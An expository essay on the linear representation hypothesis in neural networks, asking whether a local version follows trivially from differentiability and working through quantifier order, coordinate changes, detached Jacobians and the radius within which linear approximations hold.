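# Whether local linearity makes the linear representation hypothesis trivially true

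## Linear representations and smooth maps

According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks, and language models in particular, represent a concept as one fixed direction, or one fixed linear subspace, in the space of their activations. A concept is a property of the input or output, such as sentiment, grammatical gender or the day of the week. An activation is the vector of numbers, often several thousand long, that a language model computes at each layer and word position.

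The idea goes back to word embeddings, which assign a single vector to each word. In 2013 researchers noticed that the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The pattern was less consistent than this famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one widely used set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became common after a 2022 paper on toy models by Elhage and colleagues. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

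Some concepts have since turned out to lie on curves. The hypothesis can be weakened to claim only that representations are linear locally, within a small region of activation space. But every smooth function is nearly linear close to a point, so the weaker claim may be true of any network. Whether it is depends on which function is supposed to be linear and over what distance.

### A layer with two neurons

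Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so that an activation is a point in the plane. Take two concepts, cats and happiness, which *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses to illustrate its theory. Suppose a neutral text has activation (0, 0), the presence of a cat adds (1, 0), and a happy mood adds (1, 1). A happy text about a cat then has activation (2, 1).

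Two texts that differ only in whether a cat appears form a counterfactual pair, and the vector between their activations, (1, 0), is the displacement for "cat". This displacement is the same whether or not the text is happy.

Now suppose a researcher wants to detect cats from activations alone. The usual tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the coordinates with weights fitted to labelled examples. The displacement works poorly as a set of weights because its weighted sum is just the first coordinate, which equals 1 both for a neutral text about a cat and for a happy text without one. The weights (1, −1) give 1 for both texts with a cat and 0 for both texts without. So the best probe for "cat" points 45 degrees away from the displacement for "cat".

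A steering vector is a vector added to the activation while the model runs, to change how strongly a concept shows in the output. Adding (1, 0) puts a cat into any text without changing the mood. Adding the probe's weights, (1, −1), would also raise the cat score, but it would make the text less happy because the second coordinate tracks happiness.

Whether a probe succeeds depends heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues cite a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62–75% of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or the opponent reached 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers.

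### Displacement, readout and intervention

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three meanings of "linear representation".

- Displacement: all counterfactual pairs for a concept differ by vectors that point the same way. "Queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man", though the lengths may differ.
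- Readout: a linear function of the activation gives the log-odds of the concept's value, for instance that the output is French and not English.
- Intervention: adding one steering vector changes the concept in any context and leaves alone the concepts that can vary independently of it.

Their analysis concerns the last layer, where the mathematics is simple. Write λ for the activation that the context produces there, and γ(y) for the fixed vector that the model associates with a candidate next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). Divide the probabilities of two words and take the logarithm, and the normalising terms cancel:

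log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The architecture guarantees that this is linear in λ for any two words, regardless of any facts about gender. The hypothesis includes the further claim, which could easily have been false, that γ(queen) − γ(king) points the same way as γ(woman) − γ(man) and the differences for the other pairs, so that a single probe direction works for all of them.

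Park and colleagues prove a matching result for steering. If contexts that differ only in the concept always differ along one direction, then adding a multiple of that direction to λ raises the odds of "queen" against "king" and leaves the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged. They need an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, to link the direction among words with the direction among contexts. They choose one under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular.

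They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences between counterfactual words lined up with the concept's average direction far better than differences between random words did, even though they left each pair out of the average when testing it. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. They could also steer the model. Its top choice after "Long live the" was "king", but when they moved its representation far enough along the male-to-female direction, the top choice became "queen" and "king" dropped out of the top five.

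None of this carries over automatically to the middle layers, where Lee and colleagues note that probing and steering usually work best. Many nonlinear steps lie between a middle layer and the output, and no identity like the one above makes the log-odds linear there. The intervention formulation is also demanding if "any context" is taken literally. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that vectors which work on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on particular inputs. Across 36 datasets of assistant behaviour, Braun found steering more reliable where the activation differences used to compute the vector pointed in more similar directions, which is where displacement came closer to holding.

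### Why a displacement is not a readout

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain that a displacement and a probe are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. Suppose an engineer doubles the first neuron's value in the two-neuron layer and halves the weights that the next layer applies to it, which leaves every output unchanged. The displacement for "cat" changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0), and the probe changes from (1, −1) to (0.5, −1). The angle between them grows from 45 degrees to about 63, so it depends on the coordinates and not on what the network computes. Yao and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which mathematical object counts as the representation.

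The displacement claim can also be true where the readout claim is false. If we add a third concept to the plane, whether the text is a question, and it contributes (0, 1), then all three concepts have constant displacements. But no linear function returns 1 for a question and 0 for a cat text, a happy text and a neutral one, because it would have to be 0 at both (1, 0) and (1, 1). A linear function that is 0 at both of those points is 0 everywhere.

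This constraint matters for real models because they seem to represent many more concepts than they have neurons. Garg and colleagues worked out how many neurons are needed to represent m possible concepts when at most k are present in any one text. If any decoding procedure is allowed, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons suffice. If the decoding has to be linear, the number must grow almost as fast as k². They also show that a probe can work even when it is nearly perpendicular to its concept's displacement, although the two must nearly align if both have length close to 1.

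The opposite failure can occur when a concept has more than two values, such as temperature. Suppose a temperature c has the activation (c, c²), so 0, 1 and 2 map to (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). A probe that returns the first coordinate recovers the temperature exactly. But the step from 0 to 1 is (1, 1) and the step from 1 to 2 is (1, 3), so no constant displacement represents a one-degree increase.

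### The encoding map and the readout

These examples involve two functions in series. The encoding map takes a concept's value and its context to an activation. The readout takes that activation to a model output, such as the log-odds of a word. Lee and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between how a representation is formed and how it is used, and they point out that a successful probe is not evidence that the model uses the representation. The researcher supplies the probe, and the model may compute its output from something else.

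Some statements of the hypothesis constrain only the encoding map and leave the readout unconstrained. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) defines the hypothesis as the existence of a matrix A such that the activation equals A times the vector of concept values.

The encoding can be nonlinear while the readout is linear, or the reverse. If the activation follows the temperature curve (c, c²) and the output is the first coordinate, only the encoding is nonlinear. If the activation is (c, 0) and the output is the square of the first coordinate, only the readout is nonlinear. Each degree then moves the activation by the same amount, but starting from c = 0 the output rises by 1, then 3, then 5. The two nonlinearities can also cancel. If the activation is (c, c²) and the output is the square root of the second coordinate, the output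 equals the temperature for c ≥ 0, although neither map is linear. Equal steps in the output are therefore weak evidence about either map alone.

### Strong and weak forms

Versions of the hypothesis also differ in how many concepts they cover. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. ("Feature" is the field's usual word for what a network represents.) Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because its defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". They want researchers to name the model, layer, feature and dataset in every claim.

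The word "linear" is ambiguous in another way. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah distinguished the idea that features are one-dimensional from the idea that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and scale with intensity. A two-dimensional feature can still behave linearly in this sense.

The weak form covers only some concepts, but each of those has the same direction everywhere. A local version can cover every concept if a concept's direction can change from place to place.

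### The first-order approximation

The mathematics behind a local version is the first-order Taylor approximation. In words: close to a given point, a smooth function changes almost in proportion to the step. In symbols, for a function f, a point h and a small step d,

f(h + d) = f(h) + J d + remainder

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of f at h, and the remainder is the error in the linear approximation. A function is differentiable at h if, for some matrix J, the size of the remainder divided by the size of the step d goes to zero as d shrinks. How small d has to be for the remainder to be negligible relative to d depends on the function.

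If f(h) = h², then near h = 1 we have f(1 + d) = 1 + 2d + d², so J is 2 and the remainder is d². For a step of 0.1, the linear part is 0.2 and the remainder is 0.01, or 5% of the linear part. For a step of 1, the linear part is 2 and the remainder is 1, or 50%.

The formula applies to readouts as well as encoding maps. When a readout outputs a single number, J is a single row, the gradient, which gives a direction. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) expands the log-odds of a behaviour around a reference activation, such as the midpoint between the average activations with and without the behaviour, and takes the gradient there as the direction to which the behaviour is locally sensitive. This direction can differ at other activations. For example, if the output is the product of two coordinates, the gradient is (0, 1) at the point (1, 0) but (1, 0) at the point (0, 1), and these two directions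 are perpendicular.

Neural networks meet the condition almost everywhere, since they are usually trained using derivatives. The main exception is the ReLU, a common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) explains, its derivative is undefined at zero, but a network with only such kinks is exactly linear between them, so the remainder is zero for small enough steps. An encoding map for temperature can have a derivative because temperature varies continuously, but the day of the week has only seven values, so its encoding map has a derivative only after someone draws a curve through the seven points.

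A local version of the hypothesis became attractive because of how models represent the days of the week. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found the days arranged in a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. If the days are evenly spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday points almost opposite to the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single displacement can mean "one day later". Modell and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, accordingly let a feature's direction vary with its value, and treat the standard hypothesis as the special case in which the direction stays constant. A short enough arc of a circle is nearly straight, so there is still a direction for "later" around each day. This holds even if models treat the days as seven separate states with nothing meaningful in between,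 as Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring*.

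## The argument that a local version is trivially true

The case against a local version has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A neural network is a differentiable function.
2. A differentiable function has a linear approximation at every point.
3. The local version of the hypothesis asks only for a linear approximation at every point.
4. Therefore every neural network satisfies the local version, including one with random weights.

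The argument applies even to an untrained language model, whose weights are random and which has learned nothing about cats. At a typical activation, the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" still have a gradient, and a small enough step along it raises them almost in proportion to the step's length. If that is enough for "cat" to have a local linear representation, then finding one in a trained model is no evidence of what the model learned.

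Local linearity holds for every network, so it cannot explain why a particular steering vector works in a particular model, though it can still be useful, as it is in training, which follows gradients. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* similarly criticizes a different use of the word "linear". In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and people often cite this addition as a reason to trust steering vectors. A late activation is a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs, with every weight equal to 1, but a network that never adds anything up fits the same formula, with weight 1 on the latest layer and 0 on all the others. The formula also does not predict what happens when someone adds a vector partway through, because every later layer responds to it nonlinearly. The note concludes that researchers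 should judge such methods by their results.

### Discrete concepts, kinks and zero derivatives

Premise 1 is safest for the readout, because a researcher can move an activation by any small amount and see how the output changes. The encoding map for a discrete concept has a derivative only once someone has drawn a curve through the activations.

That derivative depends on which curve the researcher draws through the activations, because the network determines only the points. Suppose three successive values of a concept have activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). The straight line through them has direction (1, 0) at the first point. The curve (t, sin πt) passes through the same three points, but its direction at the first is (1, π), which is about 72 degrees away.

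The local version is even easier to satisfy for discrete concepts. Differentiability can't make it trivial there, since there is no derivative, but any two activations differ by some vector. If a text has one activation with a cat in it and another without, the difference between them is a displacement for "cat" in that context. The step from Monday to Tuesday exists for the same reason. Even a function that assigned activations to texts at random would satisfy the claim.

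In a ReLU network the exactly linear pieces can be large. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) has four, one for each quadrant. Where both coordinates are positive, it equals x − y and its gradient is (1, −1). The gradient is (1, 0) where only x is positive and (0, −1) where only y is positive. The linear approximation has no remainder for any step that stays within one quadrant. A deep ReLU network is also piecewise linear, with far more regions. The boundaries between regions have zero volume, so an activation will almost never lie exactly on one, but a step can easily cross one, which limits how far the approximation holds.

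The argument has a more serious problem where x and y are both negative. The output and its gradient are 0 throughout that quadrant. Premise 2 still holds, because the zero map is linear, but it does not determine a direction. The same happens at some smooth points, such as h = 0 for the function h². The argument therefore has to exclude points where the derivative is zero.

With that exception, the local version implies that the output responds to the activation, or that the activation responds to the concept, at least to first order. This is a very weak requirement. Even a random network will normally compute different activations for a text with a cat and a text without one, simply because the words are different.

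### The order of the quantifiers

Premise 3 carries most of the weight, and the difference between the original hypothesis and the local version comes down to word order:

- Original: there is a direction v such that, at every activation h, a step along v strengthens the concept.
- Local: at every activation h, there is a direction v such that a small step along v strengthens the concept.

The original hypothesis is much stronger than the local version because it requires the same direction v to work at every activation. The local version allows a different v at each activation, and the gradient always provides one unless it is zero.

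The gradient of the output x · y changes from point to point. It gives a direction that locally raises the output at every point except the origin, but no single direction does so everywhere. For example, a step along (1, 0) raises the output where y is positive and lowers it where y is negative.

Differentiability means that for every activation there is a Jacobian such that, for every tolerance, there is a radius within which the remainder is at most that fraction of the step. Because the radius is chosen last, it may depend on both the activation and the tolerance, and it may be tiny. If the derivative is continuous, requiring one radius that works at every activation in a closed and bounded region adds nothing by itself, because such a radius exists for every tolerance. The claim gains content only when someone states how large the radius is.

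Lee and colleagues propose that a concept is linearly represented if there is a single matrix W and a single offset b such that the prediction "W times the activation plus b" has an average error below a stated tolerance over a stated collection of texts. If the quantifiers were reversed, so that each text could have its own W and b, the definition would exclude nothing, because one could always set W to zero and b to the right answer.

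Both orders can appear in one paper. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* studies repetition and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes). It models the probability of such a behaviour as a logistic function of a linear score. The paper's first-order expansion justifies that form only near one reference activation. The main results need much more, because they concern a single low-dimensional subspace, fitted to many examples at once, in which activations with the behaviour separate from those without it. No theorem about smooth functions guarantees such a subspace. The evidence is that the researchers found compact subspaces of this kind in 23 models from four families.

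### Three senses of "local"

"Local" can mean infinitesimally close to a point, within a ball of some stated size, or within a subset of the data. Differentiability guarantees local linearity only in the first sense.

Local linearity in the infinitesimal sense guarantees little, because for any distance chosen in advance, some smooth function departs from its linear approximation well within that distance. For example, sin(1000h) is smooth and has slope 1000 at h = 0, so its linear approximation there is 1000h. At h = 0.001 the approximation gives 1 and the true value is 0.84. At h = 0.00314 the approximation gives 3.14 and the true value is about 0.

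So a claim about a ball needs a measurement. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) presents a theory of how pairs of internal representations merge during training, which assumes that they are close enough for the first-order term of the Taylor expansion to dominate the later ones. To check this, the paper compares the sizes of the first-order and second-order terms for 100 random pairs. On average the first-order term was larger throughout training, and for pairs that ended up merging it was at least ten times larger. The approximation got worse as other pairs moved apart. An untrained network also has a first-order term, but nothing guarantees that its second-order term will be ten times smaller at the distances that matter.

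In the third sense, "local" means restricted to a particular model, layer, concept and collection of texts, which Lee and colleagues call a "local setting". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, not a universal law. If y is 1 for every French text in the earlier example, where the output is x · y, then the output for those texts is x. The single direction (1, 0) therefore works for all of them, however far apart their activations are. Differentiability does not guarantee this, because the French texts could just as well have had many different values of y.

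A claim about a subset can also be trivial because the subset is too small. In a space with d dimensions, a linear function with an offset can match any labels on d + 1 points, provided the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). If a layer has 4,000 neurons and a researcher has one average activation for each day of the week, some linear probe will almost certainly return the right number for every day, and some probe would fit equally well if the numbers were shuffled. Yao and colleagues describe a related result by Kornblith and colleagues. If a comparison of two networks ignores every difference that an invertible matrix could undo, and there are at least as many neurons as inputs, then in general it cannot distinguish any two networks.

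### Which changes of coordinates count

The argument so far has treated the coordinates of activation space as fixed. If we can choose them freely, we can replace "nearly linear" with "exactly linear".

This follows from the constant-rank theorem. The rank of a Jacobian is the number of independent directions in which the output can move. The University of Toronto's *1300Y Geometry and Topology* states the theorem as follows. If a smooth map has a Jacobian of the same rank k everywhere near a point, then there are smooth coordinates on both sides in which the map is

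(x₁, …, xₘ) → (x₁, …, xₖ, 0, …, 0)

This map is exactly linear. It keeps the first k coordinates and replaces the rest with zeros.

A change of coordinates can straighten the temperature curve from the previous section, which sends c to (c, c²). If the activation has coordinates a and b, replacing b with b − a² turns the curve into (c, 0), and every extra degree then moves the activation by (1, 0). A circle of weekdays can be straightened by using angle and radius as coordinates. Each day adds a seventh of a turn to the angle, so "one day later" is a constant displacement until the week wraps around. Readouts can be made linear too. Near the point (1, 1), we can use u = x · y and y as coordinates, so that the output x · y equals u with no remainder.

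If a smooth readout has a nonzero gradient at a point, the gradient is also nonzero nearby, so the rank is 1 throughout a neighbourhood and the theorem applies. This is true even if the weights are random. The theorem doesn't apply at points where the rank changes. For example, the function h² has rank 1 everywhere except at h = 0, where its rank is 0. No change of coordinates makes it linear near h = 0, because it takes each small positive value twice there, and a linear function of one variable either never repeats a value or is constant.

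So linearity is a substantive claim only if some changes of coordinates are ruled out. The usual choice is to allow only affine changes, which multiply the activation by an invertible matrix and add a fixed vector. These send straight lines to straight lines and evenly spaced points to evenly spaced points. No affine change can straighten the curve (c, c²), so whether temperature has a constant displacement depends on the network rather than on which of the allowed coordinates we use.

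Yao and colleagues turn this into a general requirement. Anyone who makes a claim about a representation should say which changes count as merely describing the same representation differently. They compare three nested sets of changes:

| Allowed changes | Straight lines survive | Angles survive | Lengths survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isometries (rotations, reflections and shifts) | yes | yes | yes |
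| Similarities (isometries plus uniform rescaling) | yes | yes | no |
| Affine changes | yes | no | no |

A claim is stronger if it remains true under a larger set of changes. The claim that two displacements are parallel remains true under all three kinds of change, while the claim that two directions are perpendicular remains true under only the first two. The hierarchy ends with affine changes, but the same reasoning can be extended to all smooth changes. These would not preserve straight lines, so if they were allowed, the linear representation hypothesis would no longer describe a property of the representation.

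A researcher cannot simply pick the smallest set, because the architecture imposes a minimum. In an attention layer, which lets each word draw on earlier ones, the model compares vectors called queries and keys by multiplying them together. An engineer can multiply every key by an invertible matrix and every query by the compensating matrix, which changes the angles between keys but not the model's output. Yao and colleagues note that KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting stored keys according to the angles between them, could therefore delete different words in two models that compute the same function. They accept that the geometry of one trained network is a fact about that network. But to attribute it to anything more general, researchers would have to show that it recurs when they train the network again.

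There is also a reason to allow only affine changes. A layer that starts by multiplying its input by a matrix can absorb an affine change into its weights and offsets, although normalisation steps complicate this, but absorbing an arbitrary smooth warp would require a different kind of layer.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) removes any such limit from causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher looks for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swaps the part of an activation that corresponds to one variable for the same part from another input, and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Most researchers restrict the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any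 algorithm without this restriction. They then found such maps between randomly initialised language models and an algorithm that works out who receives something in a sentence with two names. The untrained models could not do this task, yet their outputs after the swaps matched the algorithm's 100% of the time.

The theorem does not apply if the map has to be linear. But Sutter and colleagues stress that this restriction is itself an assumption about how networks store information, and some concepts appear to violate it. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. However, they found that a perfect match required simpler maps as training went on. This suggests measuring how much warping a concept needs before it looks linear, because training changes that amount but not whether such a warp exists.

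### A linear system for a single input

One result seems to show that the local version is true of real language models. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) built linear systems that reproduce a model's output for a given prompt almost exactly, in models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The method relies on many operations in these models having the form A(x) · x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x that it multiplies. Attention, for instance, takes a weighted average of vectors, with weights that depend on those same vectors. Golden runs the model on a prompt, freezes every A(x) at its value for that prompt, and computes the Jacobian of the resulting function. This "detached Jacobian" consists of one matrix for each word or word fragment in the prompt. Multiplying each input vector by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's final output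 vector. The later paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³. Each set of matrices is valid only for the prompt it was computed from.

The precision confirms that Golden's decomposition is correct, but it is not evidence that the model is close to linear. For any nonzero input and any output, some matrix maps the input to the output. If the input is (1, 0) and the output is (3, 5), any matrix whose first column is (3, 5) works. This is true of every function, even one whose outputs are random. Again, allowing a different matrix for each input is a weaker condition than requiring one matrix for all inputs.

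The detached Jacobian is linear in a weaker sense than the infinitesimal approximation in premise 2, because it matches the function's value at a single point but gets the rate of change wrong. Consider Swish, a smooth relative of the ReLU that some of these models use, which multiplies x by the sigmoid of x. At x = 1 the sigmoid is 0.731, so Swish(1) = 0.731. Freezing the sigmoid gives the line 0.731 · x, which has the right value at x = 1. But the true slope of Swish there is 0.928, because the sigmoid also grows as x grows. When x goes from 1 to 1.1, Swish rises by 0.094. The true slope predicts a rise of 0.093, while the frozen line predicts 0.073, which is 22% too small. Shorter steps do not help, because the frozen line has the wrong slope.

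Golden states that the reconstruction fails in the neighbourhood of the input, and the later paper calls the model "pointwise" linear. It adds that this may matter little, because words have fixed input vectors and so no other prompt is a tiny distance away. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to break down one prediction, but it does not support the linear representation hypothesis, which is about what stays the same when a concept changes from one input to another.

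Golden also multiplied the ordinary Jacobian by the input, and the result was far from the model's output. This is compatible with the first-order approximation, which starts from the known output at a point and uses the Jacobian only to estimate the change when the input moves. Golden's test uses the Jacobian to compute the whole output. This works in a ReLU network without offsets, where doubling the input doubles the output, but there is no reason to expect it to work in a transformer. In the Swish example, it would give 0.928 at x = 1 instead of 0.731.

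The contents of the matrices are more informative than how accurately they reproduce the output. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first input position had an average "stable rank" of 1.06 in a Llama model and 1.01 in a Qwen model, meaning nearly all of its effect was along one output direction. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest directions in the later layers corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit". Differentiability does not imply that the matrices will be this simple or their directions readable. Repeating the analysis on untrained models would show how much of this comes from training.

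Golden also took matrices from a middle layer while the model processed a phrase about the Golden Gate, and blended their output into the activations for unrelated prompts. Given "Here is a painting of the", a Qwen model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Golden reports one example from each of three models and calls these pilot results. The evidence is limited but relevant, because a matrix computed for one input could easily have failed on another. If these matrices are also close to rank one, they push almost every input along the same line, much as an ordinary steering vector does.

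## The radius within which a linear approximation holds

The validity radius is the largest distance from a point at which the linear approximation's error stays within a stated tolerance. The tolerance is usually a fraction of the predicted change, so a tolerance of 10% allows an error of 0.1 when the predicted change is 1.

At a tolerance of 10%, the frozen Swish line that illustrated Golden's method has no radius because its slope is wrong. A first-order approximation has the true slope, so its radius is positive wherever that slope is not zero. The size of the radius depends on the curvature.

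### A guaranteed minimum

Suppose a readout maps an activation h to a single number, and its gradient at h is w. For a step of length r along a unit vector u, the linear approximation predicts that the readout changes by r(w · u).

The true slope along the path starts at w · u and then drifts. How fast it drifts depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose the Hessian's norm, which is the largest curvature in any direction, is at most L everywhere on the path. After a distance t the slope has then changed by at most L t. Adding up these changes from 0 to r gives the area of a triangle with base r and height L r:

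|remainder| ≤ L r² / 2

Dividing by the predicted change gives a relative error of at most L r / (2|w · u|). This is no larger than a tolerance e as long as

r ≤ 2e |w · u| / L

For the function h² at h = 1, the slope and the second derivative are both 2, so a tolerance of 10% gives a radius of 0.2. This is exact, because at that distance the predicted change is 0.4 and the remainder is 0.04. For sin(1000h) at h = 0, the slope is 1,000 and L is 1,000,000, so the formula gives a radius of 0.0002, but the actual radius is about 0.0008. The formula gives a guaranteed minimum, and the actual radius is often larger because the curvature is below L on most of the path.

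The bound L has to hold only on the path. *GAUGE* (2026), which estimates how a classifier's output would change if one piece of its evidence were different, assumes a bound only on the straight segment between the old and new values.

The radius also depends on the direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the gradient, so for the same L the guaranteed radius is about 1/64 of the radius along the gradient. The actual radius can be larger, because L is the largest curvature in any direction and only the curvature along u matters. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found that curvature differed between directions by a factor of at least 50 in every case they tested.

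A stated radius means little without the rule for measuring length. If the output curves much less in some directions than in others, a ball is a poor shape for the region where the approximation holds. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) bounds the error using a weighted length, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid. For the output x + y + 50y², all the curvature is in y, so counting a step in x at a tenth of its ordinary length allows steps in x that are ten times longer, with the same error bound.

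All of this assumes that the approximation uses the true gradient. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* derives the same L r²/2 bound for the log-odds of a behaviour, but then replaces the gradient with its projection onto a low-dimensional subspace. This adds an error proportional to r rather than r², and that error does not shrink relative to the predicted change as the step gets shorter. A claim about a particular direction or subspace can therefore fail at every distance.

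### Zero gradients and kinks

The guaranteed radius approaches zero as the gradient does. For h², the radius is 0.002 at h = 0.01. At h = 0, the linear approximation predicts no change, so the remainder is the entire change.

A researcher can avoid this by setting an absolute tolerance. If the remainder may be at most τ, the guaranteed radius is the square root of 2τ/L, which is positive even where the gradient is zero. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* notes that an error in the log-odds causes an error at most a quarter as large in the probability, so a tolerance of 0.4 in the log-odds keeps the error in the probability to at most 0.1. But a readout that ignores the concept entirely, and so has a slope of zero, would also pass this test, so the test also needs to require a minimum slope.

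A kink has no second derivative to bound, so it needs a different treatment. *GAUGE* notes that the smoothness assumption can fail when the segment crosses a boundary between the linear pieces of a network. Suppose the input to a ReLU starts at 0.3 and a step lowers it. The approximation is exact for the first 0.3, but after that the true output stays at 0 while the approximation keeps falling. At a step of 0.333, the true fall is 0.3 and the predicted fall is 0.333, so the error is 10% of the prediction. The validity radius is therefore slightly more than the distance to the kink.

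A large ReLU network can have a validity radius much larger than its linear pieces, because each kink may change the overall slope only slightly. If the slope along a path never differs from its starting value by more than 10%, the relative error of the linear approximation is also at most 10%, however many kinks the path crosses.

### Measuring the worst error in a ball

Instead of deriving a bound, researchers can search for the largest error. Work on adversarial robustness did this before interpretability research took up the question. It studies changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but make a classifier give the wrong label. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, defined a local linearity measure for an image x and a distance ε:

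γ(ε, x) = the maximum, over all changes δ of size at most ε, of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x)|

ℓ is the classifier's loss, which is high when it gives the correct label a low probability, and the size of δ is the largest change to any pixel. The expression between the bars is the remainder. This measure gives the error for a chosen distance, whereas the validity radius is how far one can go before the error exceeds a chosen limit.

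Qin and colleagues measured γ on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, for changes of up to 8 units on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. They trained the same architecture on images altered by attacks of different strengths. γ was around 10 when the training attack used one or two gradient steps, and around 0.1 when it used four or more. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of about 2.3, so an error of 10 makes the linear approximation useless.

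These networks differ by a factor of about 100 at the same distance, and differentiability cannot explain the gap because all of them have gradients almost everywhere. Training against weak attacks can produce a jagged loss surface on which gradients are a poor guide. The network then resists attacks that take a few gradient steps but fails against stronger ones.

Qin and colleagues also proved that the loss cannot change by more than the linear prediction plus γ, so they added γ to the training objective. They replaced the ReLU with a smooth version because the method requires a smooth loss. The resulting classifier for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, was 47% accurate under a strong attack that changed each pixel by up to 4 units. Training was also five times faster than with the usual method, which trains on attacked images.

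There are two reasons not to copy this measure directly for concepts. First, the researchers searched for the worst change with 50 gradient steps, which can miss the true maximum, so the reported values are lower bounds. Second, the measure looks for the worst change in any direction, which matters to an attacker, but a claim about a concept is mostly about the direction in which that concept varies. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) used a later measure that averages a squared error over random changes, which are not concept changes either. On 10,000 ImageNet images, this average was about 100 times smaller for robustly trained classifiers than for an ordinary one, or about 10 times smaller after taking the square root.

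### The distance to compare it with

The figure of 8 units per pixel comes from a convention about how much an attacker may change an image, not from the network. Activation space has no such convention, so we have no standard for calling a radius there large or small.

Suppose an activation is a single number t and the readout is tanh(t), an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. At t = 0 its slope is 1, so the linear approximation is t itself. The approximation is off by 10% when t is about 0.58. Now suppose one concept moves the activation from 0 to 0.2 and another moves it from 0 to 4.

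| Distance between the concept's values | Predicted change | Actual change | Error | Radius divided by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.197 | 1.3% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.999 | 75% | 0.15 |

For the same function, the linear approximation holds for the first concept but fails badly for the second. Centering the approximation at the midpoint helps, but not enough. With values at −2 and 2, the predicted change is still 4, while the actual change is 1.93.

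This example also shows why the curvature at the starting point is not enough to determine the radius. The second derivative of tanh is zero at t = 0, so using that value for L would suggest an unlimited radius. The second derivative's largest value over all t is 0.77, which gives a guaranteed radius of 0.26.

The most direct comparison is with the concept distance, which is how far activations move when the concept changes from one of its real values to another. Researchers can measure this distance with counterfactual pairs, but it varies from pair to pair, so they should report its distribution and not just its average. The average displacement vector can be much shorter than a typical individual displacement, because parts that point in opposite directions cancel out. A concept with many values has many distances. If seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are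 0.87 apart and the most distant ones are 1.95 apart, so an approximation might hold for "one day later" but not for "three days later".

A second option is to compare the radius with the spread of activations, such as their typical distance from the mean. The spread is easy to compute and needs no labelled concepts. It is the right comparison if a single linear approximation has to hold across all contexts. For a single concept it can mislead, because most of the spread may come from topic, syntax and other things unrelated to the concept. A radius that is tiny compared with the spread could still cover the whole step from "king" to "queen".

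The third is the steering strength needed to change the model's behaviour. This suits claims about control, and it guarantees that the distance is long enough to matter. But it depends on which change in behaviour counts and on the same nonlinear readout that is under test. With a tanh readout, for example, no finite strength raises the output to 1. Strong steering may also produce activations that no real text would produce. In tests on artificial curved surfaces, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that straight-line steering strayed further from the surface as its strength increased.

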